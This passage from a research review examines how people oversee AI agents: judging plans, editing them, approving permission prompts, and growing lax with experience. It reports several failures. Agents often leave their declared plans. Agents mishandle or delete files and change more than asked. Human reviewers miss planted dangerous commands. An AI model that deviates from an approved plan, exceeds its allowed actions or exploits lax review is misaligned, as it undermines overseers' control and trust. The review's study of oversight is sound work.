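Across all participants, plan quality had a correlation of 0.72 with calibrated trust but only 0.06 with trust. The 0.72 mostly reflects how calibrated trust is scored, which is by whether people trust good plans and distrust bad ones. Suppose people trust 87% of plans regardless of quality, and half the plans are good. Then 87% of judgements about good plans and 13% of judgements about bad plans will be calibrated, which gives a correlation of about 0.75.

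Even the 0.06 may overstate how well people spotted flaws. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered risky, and participants trusted plans less when a task felt risky to them (a correlation of −0.29). They could have distrusted a few more of the flawed plans just because the tasks felt risky, without noticing the flaws.

The flaws were easy to miss. The currency task required two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant turned each step into one action, so it would make only one of the exchanges. Participants had learned this rule in training, but a step that describes two exchanges reads naturally. In the ball puzzle, people could find any fault by keeping track of the robot and the balls. This may explain why Chen and colleagues' participants did better, although they also had far fewer kinds of mistake to look for.

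The assistant worked in a simulation, so nobody's money was at risk, and participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. People might read a plan more carefully before letting an agent pay their own credit card bill.

### Editing the plan and supervising the actions

He and colleagues also tested whether involving participants would help. Some could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

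| What people could do | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Supervise actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's trust in the assistant or improved calibration overall. The average calibration score for plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, no better than if people had trusted every plan.

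Editing helped with the currency task, where nobody could succeed without splitting the faulty step, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit got a correct result. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered the share of correct results from 89%–95% to 75%–82%. It also worsened calibration, perhaps because some people damaged the plan and went on trusting it.

Supervision was most useful for the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervisors could approve or replace every action, but they still got a correct result only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. Among people who could neither edit nor supervise, at least 57% trusted a wrong result.

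Editing also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and supervising took more effort. People who edited plans were less confident about the planning, and people who supervised actions were less confident about the execution. The calibration scores give no evidence that this lower confidence made people distrust the flawed plans in particular, which would have been useful.

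In the electricians' routing experiment, by contrast, editing helped people tell good planners from poor ones, and the interface showed the effect of every change. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could rewrite a step but couldn't see whether the plan had become better or worse. One of them mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", and suggested letting users try out a plan and then go back to edit it. The interface didn't allow this, so anyone who found a missing step during execution couldn't add it.

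### What current agents can do

The two experiments are still useful evidence about how people judge plans, but they used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are long superseded, and current agents fail much less often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When users had at least an intermediate grasp of the subject, 91% to 92% of sessions achieved at least part of what they wanted, compared with 77% for novices. A language model made these judgements by reading the transcripts. By April 2026, the leading models could complete software tasks that would take a person hours.

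As agents improve, trusting every plan becomes a better policy. If 95% of plans are good, someone who accepts them all is right 95% of the time. But that person is no better at catching the remaining 5%, and has fewer bad plans to learn from.

Some newer agents show the operator an editable plan before they act. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one from Microsoft that carries out tasks on the web and starts work once the user accepts the plan. The designers expected that working on the plan first would save users work later and let them add knowledge that the agent lacked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm tried the system. They could click on the description of each action to see the matching screenshot, which let them check what the agent did without relying entirely on its own account.

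*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another prototype, which draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and arrows for the information that passes between them. Users can select part of the graph and ask a language model to rewrite only that part, which leaves the steps they already like unchanged. However, the model receives only the selected part and its connections to the rest, not the whole plan or the earlier conversation, so users may have to repeat a preference they mentioned at the start.

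People can use a system heavily without trusting it much. All 13 people who tried this prototype used language models at least daily, but before the study they rated their trust in the models' answers at an average of 3.6 out of 7, and their habit of checking those answers at 5.3.

An agent can also ask the operator what they want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). These questions can reveal preferences the user never thought to write down, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

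### When the agent doesn't follow its plan

Approving a plan gives the operator little control if the agent then does something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller open-weight models. Each model wrote a plan, then received it as text while choosing actions one at a time. A program checked whether the agent completed every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

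The agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on web-browsing, household and software-repair tasks from three benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark. They kept to them in 42% to 68% of runs on a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks. They followed long plans least often. In one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 10% of those with eight to ten steps.

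An agent may be right to leave its plan when it discovers that a step is unnecessary or impossible, but following the plan more strictly seems to have helped here. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general step-by-step method with programs that enforced the chosen type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Some of these programs could also revise the plan or try several alternatives, so enforcement may not explain the whole improvement. The leading agents may keep to their plans more reliably than these smaller models.

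### People reject plans more often than actions

Coding agents often pause to ask permission before they run a command or open a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time.

Users have good reason to look harder at plans, because a misunderstanding of their intent is likely to show up there first and a plan is easy to change before work begins. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or unclear, in which case more of the plans would deserve rejection. Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted most of the plans they saw, but they were working on tasks written by the researchers. Claude Code users have their own goals, so they can object to a plan that meets the written request but isn't what they wanted.

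Other evidence suggests that people keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions on goals and approach but only 20% of those on how to carry them out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Fewer developers gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning (34%) than in any other activity, compared with 53% for testing. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

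An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove over-trust, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Once per session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

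That is a poor result, but the testers were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review, because it published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default.

Reading every prompt takes a lot of time for little visible benefit. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes ten seconds. A developer would spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command. That reading might be worthwhile if the command could delete a company's customer records, but the developer would see hundreds of harmless prompts first.

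A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of the 290, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Since these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often either situation leads to harm.

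People can also approve something without reviewing it even if they don't trust it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed with information.

Developers who carefully check an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. A review of the finished code may not reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted something while working.

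### How approval changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

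This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more problems. A new user can stop an unwanted action by rejecting the prompt, while someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people object to the same number of actions. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to let it run from the start.

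Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other precautions. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may explain the difference, because it gives people more chances to experience a problem. These findings rely on developers' own reports of what they do.

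Records of real reviews show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines became about a fifth less common between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

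Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would have fewer faults to point out. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly and that the agents received updates during the study.

Anthropic's experiment with the testers avoids this problem because the planted commands were always dangerous. Testers rejected about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the strongest evidence here that people pay less attention as they approve more prompts, but some of the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the beginning.
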